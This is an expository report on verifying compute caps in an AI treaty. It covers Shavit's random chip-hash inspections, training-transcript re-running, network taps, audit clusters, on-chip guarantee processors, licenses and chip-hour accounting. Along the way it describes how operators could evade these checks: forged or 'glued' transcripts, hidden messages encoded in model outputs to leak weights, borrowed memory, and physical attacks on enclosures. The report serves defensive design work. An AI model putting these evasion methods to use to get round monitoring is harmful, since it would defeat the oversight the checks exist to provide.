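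Nearly all of the 8.8 hours behind the false-alarm figure were idle time. Text generation produced no false alarms, but it ran for only 28 minutes, which is too short to rule out a rate of six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 27,000 a day at a site with 10,000 chips. A large hidden run should set off alarms on thousands of chips at once, which might make it easy to tell from scattered errors, but the experiment used only one chip and so could not test this.

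An alarm also shows only that the work doesn't match the declaration, so permitted work that the operator forgot to declare triggers it just as training does. A new model or a major software change may require another recording and another review of the code. A company that serves the same few models for months could probably accept that, but a research group that changes its software every day would need an inspector in the building almost all the time.

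## Re-running a sample of declared work

An operator who declares a job can also give the verifier enough information to repeat part of it. If trusted machines get the same result, that is much stronger evidence than a familiar pattern of power use, because a false description would have to produce the same numbers. Scher and Thiergart expect partial re-running to verify practically everything about a training run, including the model's design and its data. To check a compute cap, the verifier can usually calculate the total compute from the model's size and the amount of data.

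Repeating a whole run of 10^25 FLOP would take another 10^25 FLOP, so the verifier repeats only a sample. Since no operator will show a rival its weights and data, the verifier has to repeat the sample on machines that both sides trust, which are probably the hardest part to build.

### Shavit's protocol

Most designs rely on cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of digits, and nobody can feasibly find a second file that gives the same string. An operator can therefore hand over the hash now and the file later, and the verifier can tell whether the file has changed. The hash serves as a commitment, which binds the operator to the file's contents without revealing them.

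In 2023 Shavit combined hashes with random inspections in a protocol for training runs:

1. At random moments, each chip pauses, copies the part of the model's weights in its memory, and hashes the copy. Secure hardware protects the hash from alteration, and the operator keeps the copy.
2. For every run, the operator keeps a transcript. It contains the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the model saved along the way. The verifier gets only hashes of these.
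3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check them for tampering and collect their hashes.
4. For each hash, the operator has to say which transcript it belongs to.
5. The verifier picks pairs of neighboring checkpoints. Trusted machines start from the earlier one, repeat the recorded training steps, and compare the result with the later one and with any copy a chip made in between.
6. If the transcript holds up, the same machines work out whether the run obeyed the rule.

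The copies in step 1 must be taken at random moments, or the operator could swap in harmless weights just before each one. One copy can be enough to expose a run, because even a single chip's share of a model contains millions or billions of values, and an unrelated run would essentially never produce the same ones. But one chip's share doesn't show how large the run was, so the operator needs transcripts for small runs too.

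### How many chips to inspect

Let q be the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part in the forbidden run and made at least one hash during it. As with the search for missing chips, inspecting s chips finds at least one such chip with probability 1 − (1 − q)^s. For a run that fits within one inspection period, Shavit's formula amounts to

q = H ÷ (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × T))

H is the number of operations in the run, a is the number one chip performs per day, T is the run's length in days, C is the number of chips the operator owns, and f is the average number of hashes per chip per day. The first part is the share of the operator's chips that the run needs. The second part is the chance that a chip in the run made at least one hash.

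Suppose an operator with 100,000 H100s performs 10^25 FLOP in 30 days. Shavit assumes that chips work at full speed, so the run needs about 3,860 of them, or 3.9%. If each chip makes a hash every ten days on average, 95% of the chips in the run will have made at least one by the end of the month, so q, the share of all chips that have made a hash during the run, is 3.7%. Inspectors would need to check 62 chips a month for a 90% chance of finding one of these. At the running example's 40% utilization, the run would occupy two and a half times as many chips, and inspectors would need to check only 24. Assuming full speed therefore overstates the number of inspections needed.

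A hash from the first 10^25 operations does not prove a violation, since the operator might have stopped there. H in the formula therefore has to be only the work done after the run passes the cap, and Shavit guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the cap. The parties could deal with this by setting a monitoring threshold at half the cap and looking for undeclared runs above it, which would take about 125 inspections a month.

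A cheater gains little by using fewer chips for longer, because those chips then go through more rounds of inspection. Shavit finds that doing so lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. Spreading a run over several companies is more of a problem, and a government could order companies to do this. The verifier would then have to sample the whole country's chips as if one operator owned them.

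Shavit estimated that finding a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Those 10 million chips equal 30 million H100s, so the estimate still roughly fits today's stock. The draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP would require about 2,300 inspectors.

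### False transcripts

Step 5 comes from proof of learning, a method that Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 for settling who owns a model. Only the party that trained the model should have a full set of checkpoints, and a judge can repeat the training between a few of them. Shavit reports that later papers showed that false transcripts could pass the original check. When Shavit wrote, the known fixes were rules of thumb, and nobody had proved any version secure.

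A treaty needs more than that, because an operator who breaks it has the true transcript and can doctor it, whereas someone who steals a model has only the finished weights. A state might also use more computing for the forgery than it used for the training run. Shavit therefore rates a protocol by the most computing that the verifier needs for a check and the least that a cheater needs for a forgery with a real chance of passing. The forgery should need far more computing than the run did. Shavit left finding such a protocol as an open problem.

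An operator could evade a compute cap by misreporting where a run began. For example, it could report a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP as four runs under the cap, each starting from the final weights of the one before. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that the verifier can regenerate from a short seed. A developer who builds on an existing model would presumably have to attach that model's training transcript, which the verifier needs anyway to add up the total compute.

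The operator could still try to hide a false join between the random start and weights that were already trained. Baker and colleagues use the term "gluing" for passing off pieces of different runs as one run. Random re-running is unlikely to find a single false join. If one of 10,000 segments is false, re-running 300 of them at random has a 3% chance of finding it.

Baker and colleagues therefore favor running tests that need little compute on every segment, following 2023 work by Choi and colleagues on proof of training data. One test checks whether each checkpoint does unusually well on the data listed just before it, since a model tends to do so on examples it has just seen. Another compares the checkpoints' performance with scaling laws, since a model shouldn't go from random weights to high performance in a few minutes.

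The operator could also commit to its data and settings before the run starts, so that it couldn't tailor them to chip records that don't exist yet. This works poorly for reinforcement learning, because much of the data doesn't exist at the start. The verifier can also keep some of its tests secret until the operator has committed to a transcript.

The compute and storage needed for re-running depend on how often the operator saves the model. With 100 billion weights, the model in the running example would need about a million training steps. A checkpoint every 100 steps divides the run into 10,000 segments. Repeating 300 of them would give a 95% chance of catching a transcript in which 1% of the segments are false. This would occupy about 300 H100s for 29 days, or 3% of the original run's compute, but at roughly a terabyte each, the checkpoints would fill 10,000 terabytes. A checkpoint every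 1,000 steps would cut the storage to a tenth, but repeating 300 segments would then take 30% of the original compute. Shavit thinks operators would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%.

### Why honest runs don't repeat exactly

Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each addition rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. An AI chip performs a huge number of additions in an order that depends on the hardware and software. Each training step builds on the rounding errors of the last, so the results of two honest runs of the same training slowly diverge.

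The verifier therefore repeats short segments and accepts a result that is close enough:

distance between recorded and repeated weights < ε

The tolerance, ε, depends on the noise in the hardware and the number of steps. If it is too small, honest operators will fail the check, and if it is too large, a forged segment can pass by ending close to the correct result. *OVIG* (2026) describes exact repetition as difficult to deploy in training optimized for speed. It proposes comparing gradients instead, with a tolerance based on measured variation between honest runs.

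### Recomputing a model's answers

A site that claims to do only inference has no training transcript, but the verifier can check its answers. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes how network taps, devices that record the data passing through a cable, could be used for this. A tap on each cable between a group of chips and the outside world hashes everything that passes. The verifier receives the hashes, while the operator keeps the data and a list of what each stretch of traffic was, such as one model's answer to one request.

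Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to an isolated audit cluster. The cluster confirms that the data fits the hashes, runs the recorded request on the declared model, and compares the new answer with the recorded one. An operator who can't supply the data fails the check. If the data fits but the answers differ, either the declaration was false or something malfunctioned, and an investigation starts.

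Checking an answer can take less time than generating it. In a method called DiFR, the trusted machine processes the request and the finished answer together instead of generating the answer again one token at a time. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the site. If 0.1% of records are false, about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Hidden training need not create any false records. If a tenth of a site's chips train a model in secret, every answer from the other nine-tenths can be genuine. Compute accounting has to determine whether the site had chips to spare. Network taps can make it hard to get the secret model out of the building, because its weights would have to pass through a tapped cable whose traffic the operator may later have to explain.

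If the audit cluster accepts answers that differ slightly from its own, the operator can encode a hidden message by choosing among the acceptable ones. Cankaya and colleagues cite a test in which checking cut the capacity of this channel from a theoretical 17 bits per token to about 0.1. At that rate, a site where 200,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens a second could still leak 40 megabits per second, or a terabyte of weights in under three days. A site with 10,000 such chips could leak a model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, in about nine days.

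Cankaya argues that exact repetition would close this gap with little overhead. The operator would have to record the type of chip, the exact weights, how the chips divide the work, the software versions and how many requests the chips process together. Only the last of these changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has built an emulator that reproduces the rounding of a model with 4 billion weights without the same hardware, though it is a proof of concept not designed for speed. According to Cankaya and colleagues, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released software in April 2026 that makes a frontier model's calculations repeatable, apparently with very little slowdown. If that also works elsewhere, a verifier could reasonably demand exact matches for inference, though training is further behind.

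Taps are cheap if they are placed only at the edge of the site. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, puts their upfront cost at less than 0.01% of the data center's. For inference, a tap can cover a pod of only a few hundred chips. For training, the verifier would have to tap the whole cluster at its edge or record samples from the fast internal links, which is much harder.

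### A tap that neither side has to trust

The verifier has no reason to trust a tap that the operator built, and the operator won't let a rival's device read its traffic unless it can see everything the device sends out. In June 2026 Cankaya and colleagues published a design for a gateway meant to satisfy both parties.

All traffic between the data center and the outside passes through the gateway. The gateway overwrites the parts of each packet's header that the operator could use for hidden messages, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing reveals little. The replacement values must be random, and neither side can be the one to choose them. Each side therefore commits to a number, both sides then reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines the two.

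The gateway hashes the packets' contents and sends the hashes to the verifier through an optical fiber. A splitter, which in its simplest form is two strands of glass fused together, gives the operator a copy of the signal. The operator recomputes the hashes to check that nothing else was sent. Both sides can inspect the splitter under a microscope, which is far easier than inspecting a chip.

The design leaves a few small leaks. For example, an operator could fake hardware failures and encode a message in where the answers break off, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would carry only about 1,000 bits a day at a site with 200,000 chips. Hidden messages in the answers themselves are by far the largest leak.

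Cankaya and colleagues had not built the device when they published the design. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100,000 megabits. Stock exchanges and military networks already use similar components, so speed is probably not the main obstacle. A greater worry is that the design relies on the gateway being the only way out, so someone would also have to guard the building against radio transmitters and signals sent along the power lines. The design also wouldn't stop an operator from hiding instructions or training data in incoming requests.

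### Checking what is in memory

A hidden run has to store its weights between steps, and Cankaya suggests memory challenges as an optional way to look for them. The verifier asks a server for random pieces of the data it should be holding and times the replies. A server can read its own main memory in about 0.1 microseconds (millionths of a second). Fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds, and reading from even a very fast drive takes about three. A slow reply suggests that the data was stored elsewhere, leaving the memory free for other uses.

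In a stricter version, the verifier wipes the server's memory by filling all of it with incompressible random data, then asks the server to return randomly chosen pieces. If the operator had held back 5% of the memory, 60 requests would have a 95% chance of including a missing piece. The operator loses any model hidden in that memory unless it has saved a copy elsewhere. A wipe takes tens of minutes for a pod's memory and hours for its drives, and the chips can't do their normal work during that time.

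There is little evidence that these checks work. Cankaya describes the wiping experiments by the engineering firm Amodo as early work, and knows of no demonstration that a network probe can tell one server's memory from its neighbor's. If a probe can't do this, a server could borrow its neighbor's memory undetected. The verifier might have to disconnect servers from each other during the test, which would make frequent checks very disruptive.

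### The cluster that both sides have to trust

Re-running declared work requires machines that handle the operator's secrets. The verifier needs to trust that these machines will report any mismatch, and the operator needs to trust that they will reveal nothing else. Shavit proposed an isolated cluster with no permanent storage, run by a neutral party or jointly by both sides. It would check the operator's data against the hashes, repeat the work, and report only whether the operator had passed.

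But whichever side supplies the chips could rig them. The operator could make them report a pass, and the verifier could use them to smuggle out data. Inspection can't rule this out, because researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem when they need to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning its design. According to Cankaya, three decades of research into electronics that both sides could trust has succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. A cluster that can run a large AI model is among the most complex computers there are.

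Cankaya therefore proposes an audit cluster with at least three separate systems from different supply chains: one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. The two sides would not need to find chips they both trust. Every system would receive the same data and repeat the work. The cluster would release a verdict only if all the systems agreed, so a single rigged system could block a verdict but not forge one.

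Even the fast AI chips inside each system don't have to be trustworthy. A small, simple computer gives them the inputs but not the operator's declared answer, then compares their output with that answer itself. This prevents a rigged chip from faking a match by copying the declared answer.

Keeping the data secret is the harder part. The verifier's system could leak one bit about the data it had seen each time it deliberately reported a mismatch, so the parties would have to limit the number of mismatches. Slow leaks from a data center may be tolerable because a model is so large, but the audit cluster also handles customers' messages, where a few bits might matter. The cluster may need only three racks, which makes it easier to guard. Putting a cluster in every data center would create many places for a leak, while sharing a few clusters between data centers would mean moving secret data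 out of the buildings.

The parties also have to decide how to interpret a mismatch, since cheating, a software bug or a stray cosmic ray can all cause one. The agreement won't last long if the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, but an operator who can blame every mismatch on a bug can cheat fairly safely. Cankaya wants long testing to learn which errors are normal, and an agreed series of steps for investigating the rest. Exact repetition would also help, since it removes the most common innocent explanation for a mismatch.

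Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the private data behind it, might one day replace the audit cluster. They are very slow to produce. One system needed 803 seconds on an NVIDIA A100 to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens correctly, whereas the chip would normally process those tokens in about a second or less. The verifier needs only a sample, however, and a thousand such proofs would occupy one chip for about nine days. A larger problem is that the proofs use whole numbers and don't reproduce the chips' rounding. Matching the chips' results exactly would require an emulator inside the proof, and nobody knows yet how much computation that would add.

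### Pilots and test racks

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes a pilot that combines network taps and DiFR on a rack of NVIDIA H200s. The firm is also working on packet hashing, tap design and memory wipes. The announcement contains no test results.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a test the company is setting up on two servers with eight H100s each, inside a government-funded research institute that will run its normal work on them. The institute controls the red team, which will try to break the verification system, and sets the test plan without showing it to Lucid in advance. The results will be public even if the system fails. This independence is valuable because in most experiments on recognising training from power and chip readings, the same researchers designed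 both the detector and the disguises.

The first version of Lucid's system compares the operator's list of jobs with power and network readings and uses secure hardware to confirm which model is loaded, but it doesn't re-run any jobs. One target is to estimate computing from power use to within 10%. In the running example, a 10% error would be 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's entire cap. Lucid plans to develop re-running for its partners' clusters within the project's 18 months. It says that 16 chips are not a frontier cluster and that nobody has worked out how to scale the system to 100,000.

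The published results so far are mostly about algorithms, such as the limit on hidden messages and the emulator for exact repetition. Lucid Computing cites a progress review by Amodo, which found that the algorithms had advanced significantly, but that work on securing the servers that do the re-running and on proving that taps are correctly installed was not on track. The review also found that adversarial testing of re-running had not started.

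The field is also very small. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a Berkeley workshop where about 40 people mostly agreed on a basic design in which the operator declares its work, devices added to existing data centers record evidence, and an isolated cluster checks it. The participants also found that mainland China has essentially no research community working on verification for AI treaties. An audit cluster for a US-China agreement would need a system that Chinese engineers had built and tried to break, and few of them seem to be working on one.

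## Secure hardware on or beside the chip

The parties could put a small, protected processor next to each AI chip instead of sending samples of work to a separate cluster. The processor would check the work and report only whether the operator had followed the rule, so the weights and data would never have to leave the building. It could also stop the chip from breaking the rule, which a camera or power meter can't do.

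### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the most developed version of this idea, called FlexHEG. A "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and everything else, so all data and instructions pass through it. It can use a private key to sign statements about the chip's work, such as that training a model took less than a certain amount of compute, without revealing the exact amount.

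A sealed enclosure surrounds the chip and the processor. If its sensors detect an attempt to break in, they trigger a circuit that erases the key and perhaps also destroys the chip by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses.

The parties can update the rules after installation. The processor accepts new rules only if they are signed by an agreed authority, which could be the chip's owner or a group of states. To prevent owners from ignoring updates, the processor could block the chip if no update arrives for about three months. The parties could also leave out enforcement and use the device only to produce evidence.

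### Snapshots, links and approved code

The simplest way to use a secure processor to verify a compute cap is to have it record evidence. It could create and protect the random memory hashes that Shavit's inspections need. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) warn that a sophisticated attacker might fake the readings if they pass through other components before reaching the processor.

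The processor could also control which chips work together. It would encrypt everything its chip sends and share the key only with processors on an approved list, so no other chip could use the data. This would divide a site into pods without slow cables, and the parties could change a pod's size by approving a new list. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links would take about 3% of the chip's computing power.

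Allowing the chip to run only approved code is more restrictive. In one version, developers build their programs from a fixed library of operations, and the secure processor logs each operation as the chip performs it. The processor also reruns a random sample of the operations to catch false log entries. Petrie and Aarne suggest using a processor about as fast as one of the 192 computing units on NVIDIA's Blackwell chip. This processor could recheck roughly 0.5% of the work.

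To prevent training, a list of approved code would have to consist of whole programs rather than basic operations, because training and inference use nearly the same arithmetic. Someone would have to review each new program. Like recorded baselines, this approach would suit large inference services much better than research groups.

### Counting the operations behind a model

A counter on each chip can show how much work the chip did, but not which model the work went into. The 10,000 H100s in the running example perform the same 10^25 FLOP whether they train one large model or a hundred small ones. The operator could also describe the stages of one long run as several unrelated runs.

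Petrie and Aarne therefore propose a count that travels with the data:

1. The operator switches each chip off and on, which clears its memory, and the guarantee processor starts a new count at zero.
2. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the processor attaches a list of every chip whose work could have influenced that data, with a count for each.
3. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own list. For chips already on the list, it keeps the higher count.
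4. When a finished model leaves the site, the processor signs the list.

Keeping a separate count for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. A single running total would count the first chip's work twice and reach 5,000, while the list gives the correct 3,000. A list covering a million chips would take only about 30 megabytes.

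The count can still miss work that never contributes a message, such as failed attempts at generating practice answers. Data from outside creates a larger gap. An operator could train a model almost to the cap, export the weights, and bring them back as "training data" with a count of zero.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could vouch for incoming data, or that the processor could accept it only after a delay of several months. With a three-month delay, an operator could train up to the cap of 10^25 FLOP, wait, and then use the same amount of compute again. It would reach twice the cap in about five months instead of two, and a state might well accept the extra time.

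They would let in small amounts of unexplained data, but user requests soon add up to a large amount. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes, and a site with 10,000 H100s receives that much text in 28 hours, by Clymer's estimate of average traffic. The operator would probably have to keep the chips that serve users separate from those that train models.

### Licenses that run out

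Offline licensing is a simpler control that lets a chip work only for a limited time or amount of computation before it needs new permission. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a license as a small signed file that identifies one chip, has a unique number, and allows a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. The chip checks the signature, confirms that the license is unused and meant for that chip, then counts down the cycles and stops at zero. The operator can deliver the file by any route, so the chip needs no internet connection.

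Petrie's example license allows 10^15 cycles, which would last just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. If each of 10,000 H100s received one, the most the site could do is

10,000 chips × 163 hours × 3,600 × 10^15 FLOP per second ≈ 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP

At full speed, one round of licenses allows a total of at most 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below a cap of 10^25, but a second round could take the total above it. The calculation has to assume full speed because a clock cycle counts the same however much work the chip does in it. At 40% utilization, the actual total after one round would be only 2.4 × 10^24. With 8-bit numbers at full speed, it could be 1.2 × 10^25, so the first round alone could exceed the cap.

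Licenses counted in operations would be more precise than licenses counted in clock cycles, though Petrie considers cycles easier to track. Either way, the limit applies to the site and not to a model, because the operator keeps the weights when a license expires and can continue the same training run under the next one. To enforce a cap without shutting down legal work, the regulator would have to make each renewal depend on evidence of how the operator used the last license.

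Regulators would also need to prevent stockpiling, since an operator with a year's worth of unused licenses could ignore a refusal to issue more. Petrie proposes that chips prove they have used up their old licenses before they get new ones.

Parts of this have commercial precedents. O'Gara and colleagues mention Intel On Demand, which makes customers buy licenses to unlock features of a chip they already have. In 2021 NVIDIA restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips. Petrie thinks this was probably harder because the chips had to detect a particular kind of work. But a company enforcing a sales contract doesn't usually have to protect against a state taking the chip apart.

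### New chips, added devices and firmware

The parties could install such controls in three main ways. The times below are forecasts from 2024 and 2025.

| Approach | Expected time | Expected cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update the firmware, the chip's built-in software | About 1 year | Mostly engineering time | Physical attacks, such as a voltage pulse that disrupts the signature check |
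| Add a device to existing chips | 2–4 years | $10–100 million for development | An attacker may be able to separate the device from the chip |
| Build it into new chips | 1–4 years to change the designs, then 2.7–3.9 years to displace older chips at the frontier | Less than 1% of the chip's area for one off-switch design | Does nothing for chips already sold |

The best place for an added device may be the network card that links a server to the rest of the cluster, because much of the data for a large run passes through it and operators can replace it without replacing the AI chip. Building the controls into the chip instead gives better access and makes tampering harder. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across each chip. Each block would check the license and disable an essential function if the license had expired, so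 an attacker would have to defeat many blocks on every chip.

These forecasts assumed that chip makers would cooperate, and progress has been slow. Petrie thought in April 2024 that firmware licensing could be ready within 12 months. Scher and Thiergart thought later that year that engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rated both hardware-enforced licensing and FlexHEG as needing research, its category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. The paper reviews 20 mechanisms, including these:

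| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Physical inspections, cloud companies' records, rough power monitoring, export controls |
| Near term | Chip registries, location checks by software, outside limits on cluster size |
| Needs research | Operation counters secure enough for a treaty, FlexHEG, proof of training, off-switches, hardware-enforced licenses |
| Speculative | Joint cryptographic approval of each training run, link limits built into chips |

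The ratings come from published literature, not tests, and one part was already out of date. The paper repeats a 2025 finding that NVIDIA's protected computing mode, which shields a job from the rest of the machine, did not work across several chips. But VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts all the links among its 72 AI chips. This encryption is only one ingredient of a FlexHEG for a whole rack. The others are still missing because NVIDIA's customers want protection from outsiders, whereas a treaty needs hardware that is secure against the customers themselves.

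Petrie and Aarne estimate that if a chip maker started work in January 2027, an added device would come into use between 2029 and 2031, and built-in controls would displace unprotected chips between late 2030 and late 2034. The displacement dates are too optimistic for a low cap, because they are based on when old chips stop being useful at the frontier. Ten thousand H100s will still be able to break a cap of 10^25 FLOP after that point.

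*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) expects older chips to run for years with few or no guarantees. Baker and colleagues think states may have to replace insecure chips, but also suggest monitoring those chips with separate devices. The parties would therefore have to monitor the millions of chips already sold using added devices, inspectors and network taps, or switch them off.

### Whose hardware, and who holds the switch

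A state has good reason to distrust a processor that its rival designed or made. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the entire design and letting experts from each side take apart randomly chosen devices to check that they match it. Petrie and Aarne add that three processors from different manufacturers could check each other's results, with at least two having to agree, so that one rigged processor could not approve a forbidden run by itself.

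Physical checks can't rule out every form of sabotage, and Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that extra processors might give a saboteur more chances to disrupt the chip. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their gateway to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The gateway needs no jointly trusted processor and seems easier for rivals to accept, but it can't count operations inside the building.

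A government that could remotely switch off another country's AI chips could use that power to damage a rival's economy, and a thief who stole the signing keys could use it for blackmail. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates remote disablement as politically speculative for this reason, regardless of technical progress.

The usual reply is to require several signatures, which works only with more than two parties. If the United States and China both had to sign every license, either could shut down the other's chips by refusing. If one signature were enough, each could license itself. If other countries joined to make five signatories, and any three could issue a license, neither rival could force a shutdown alone, though either could with two allies.

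The parties could also guarantee a minimum level of service. In one RAND proposal, a chip without a valid license slows to 1% of its normal speed. At that speed, 10,000 H100s would take almost eight years to reach 10^25 FLOP, but only 290 days to reach 10^24. Petrie and Aarne warn that if the parties make such a minimum irrevocable, they can't fix security flaws in it without the users' cooperation.

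Using the hardware only for verification avoids most of this problem and seems easier to negotiate, but the parties would have no automatic way to stop a violation. Even hardware that enforced the cap would not bind a chip-making state forever. Petrie and colleagues accept that such a state could gradually leave the agreement by producing chips without the controls.

### A state with years to attack the device

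The operator keeps the device in its own building and has unlimited time to study it. According to a talk abstract from BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference, an attacker with enough time can copy a chip's design and extract secrets while the chip is running.

A tamper-responsive enclosure is designed to destroy the secrets inside it before an intruder can reach them. Cutting or drilling the walls changes the electrical properties of a fine conductive mesh inside them, and other sensors monitor for lasers, radiation and sudden temperature changes. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale with the highest rating under the main American standard for such protection. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, but Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that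 is hard to estimate.

AI chips are also awkward to seal. A single chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure. Chips break down, and every repair is a chance to tamper with the hardware. A larger enclosure around a whole rack would be easier to build, but one successful break-in would expose many chips.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that perfect protection is unnecessary, because even a state could not economically take apart thousands of chips one by one. If a laboratory could defeat one enclosure a day, 100 laboratories would need 100 days for the 10,000 chips in the running example. The argument is weaker for a low cap. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, 1,000 chips would be enough to exceed the cap, and ten laboratories could prepare them in 100 days. The argument also fails if studying one device reveals a software flaw that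 can be exploited on all of them, or if someone sabotages the devices at the factory.

The paper's preferred standard is tamper evidence, meaning that an attack leaves traces inspectors can find. If a state had opened a tenth of the chips at a site, inspectors who examined 30 at random would have about a 96% chance of picking at least one opened chip. They would still have to recognise the damage. Petrie and Aarne note that attackers have reportedly found ways to defeat some of the seals inspectors used during the Cold War.

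## Adding up chip-hours to see whether a hidden run would fit

Inspectors will never have equally good evidence about every chip. They may have re-run a sample of jobs at one site and have only power readings from another, while a few hundred chips have dropped out of the registry. Compute accounting combines this evidence. The verifier adds up all the chip-hours a party had during some period, subtracts those used for other work, and checks whether a forbidden run would fit in the remainder. Scher and Thiergart expect data centers to make their case this way, though they call it "a non-trivial argument" for most ways of classifying work.

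### The leftover

The verifier can rule out a forbidden run if

L + (D − V) + (e + g) × V < R

- L is the most chip-hours that unlocated chips could have supplied.
- D is the total number of chip-hours at declared sites.
- V is the part of D that the verifier has accepted as permitted work or idle time.
- e is the share of V that could be false without the verifier noticing.
- g is the share of V that the operator could have freed by doing the declared work more efficiently than it admitted.
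- R is the number of chip-hours that a forbidden run needs.

The gap g comes mainly from repeated calculations. An operator that falsely claims its chips repeated every forward pass frees about a quarter of that job's chip-hours.

Suppose a party declares one site of 10,000 H100s, which has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year. At most 200 other chips are unlocated, which adds up to 1.75 million chip-hours. The verifier has accepted 99% of the site's hours, leaving 0.88 million, and e and g are 2% each, or 3.47 million together. The leftover is therefore 6.1 million chip-hours. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs 6.9 million in the running example, so it wouldn't fit. It would fit if the operator trained with 8-bit numbers, which lowers R to 3.5 million. A party with ten times as many chips and the same percentages would have 61 million chip-hours left over, enough for almost nine forbidden runs.

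The table shows what share of a year's chip-hours a forbidden run would use. The errors and omissions must add up to less than that share.

| H100-equivalents | Cap of 10^24 FLOP | Cap of 10^25 FLOP | Cap of 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 7.9% | The run doesn't fit |
| 100,000 | 0.08% | 0.8% | 79% |
| 1.7 million (OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025) | 0.005% | 0.05% | 4.7% |
| 20 million (roughly the world's stock) | 0.0004% | 0.004% | 0.4% |

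Random errors partly cancel out over many chips, so a larger stock needn't make the total less accurate in percentage terms. But a wrong assumption about every chip biases the total, and a cheater will look for that kind of error.

The table also assumes that the run lasts at most a year. An operator willing to train for two years has twice as many chip-hours to hide the run in, so every figure halves. Closing the accounts each month wouldn't solve this, because the operator keeps the weights and can use each month's leftover chip-hours to continue the same run.

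Linking sites has a similar effect. Suppose there are a hundred sites with 10,000 chips each. The verifier could tolerate an error of 7.9% at each site if no two could work on the same model, but if they could all work together, the errors would add up and the tolerance would fall to 0.08%, or about eight chips per site. Slow connections would lower the model's quality but not the number of operations. The traffic checks that Seferis and Fist propose for cloud companies would also help if they could show that sites were not exchanging training data.

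### Positive and negative claims

A positive claim is that a particular chip did a particular job. Re-running a sample of declared work supports such claims. Each claim covers only the hours of its job and has its own e and g. The verifier needs positive claims for nearly all of a site's chip-hours, and all their errors go into the same sum.

A negative claim is that a chip could not have joined a large run, for example because it was off or in a pod with slow outside links. Negative claims are easier to add up because the verifier doesn't have to know how the chip spent its time, so e and g don't matter for that chip. If pods can't pool their leftover chip-hours, the verifier can also compare each pod with the cap separately instead of adding them all together.

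A pod of 128 H100s provides 1.1 million chip-hours in a year, enough for 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The site in the running example would have 78 such pods. The verifier could rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP there without knowing what any pod was computing, because the operator would have to connect at least seven pods in secret to break the cap within a year. But a single flaw in the link limiters might let the operator connect all 78. The method stops working under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, because the operator could break that cap with one pod, and the verifier would have to go back to checking jobs.

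*Notes on software based compute usage verification* mentions a blunt way to fix a chip's use in advance, which is to have an American and a Chinese technician together set up each chip as a server for a known model. If that took ten minutes per chip, ten pairs could set up 10,000 chips in about four working weeks. Someone would then have to guard the chips against later changes.

Baker and colleagues point out that verification is easier when only positive claims need to be checked. A company that wants to prove how it trained one model doesn't have to account for its other chips. But a party that says it stayed under a compute cap is making a negative claim about all its chips, so the verifier needs a full account of them.

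### Crediting a job with the right number of hours

Once the verifier has confirmed that a declared job took place, it has to decide how many chip-hours to subtract for it. Baker and colleagues describe three methods.

The simplest is to assume that the operator worked efficiently:

chip-hours credited = operations declared ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilization)

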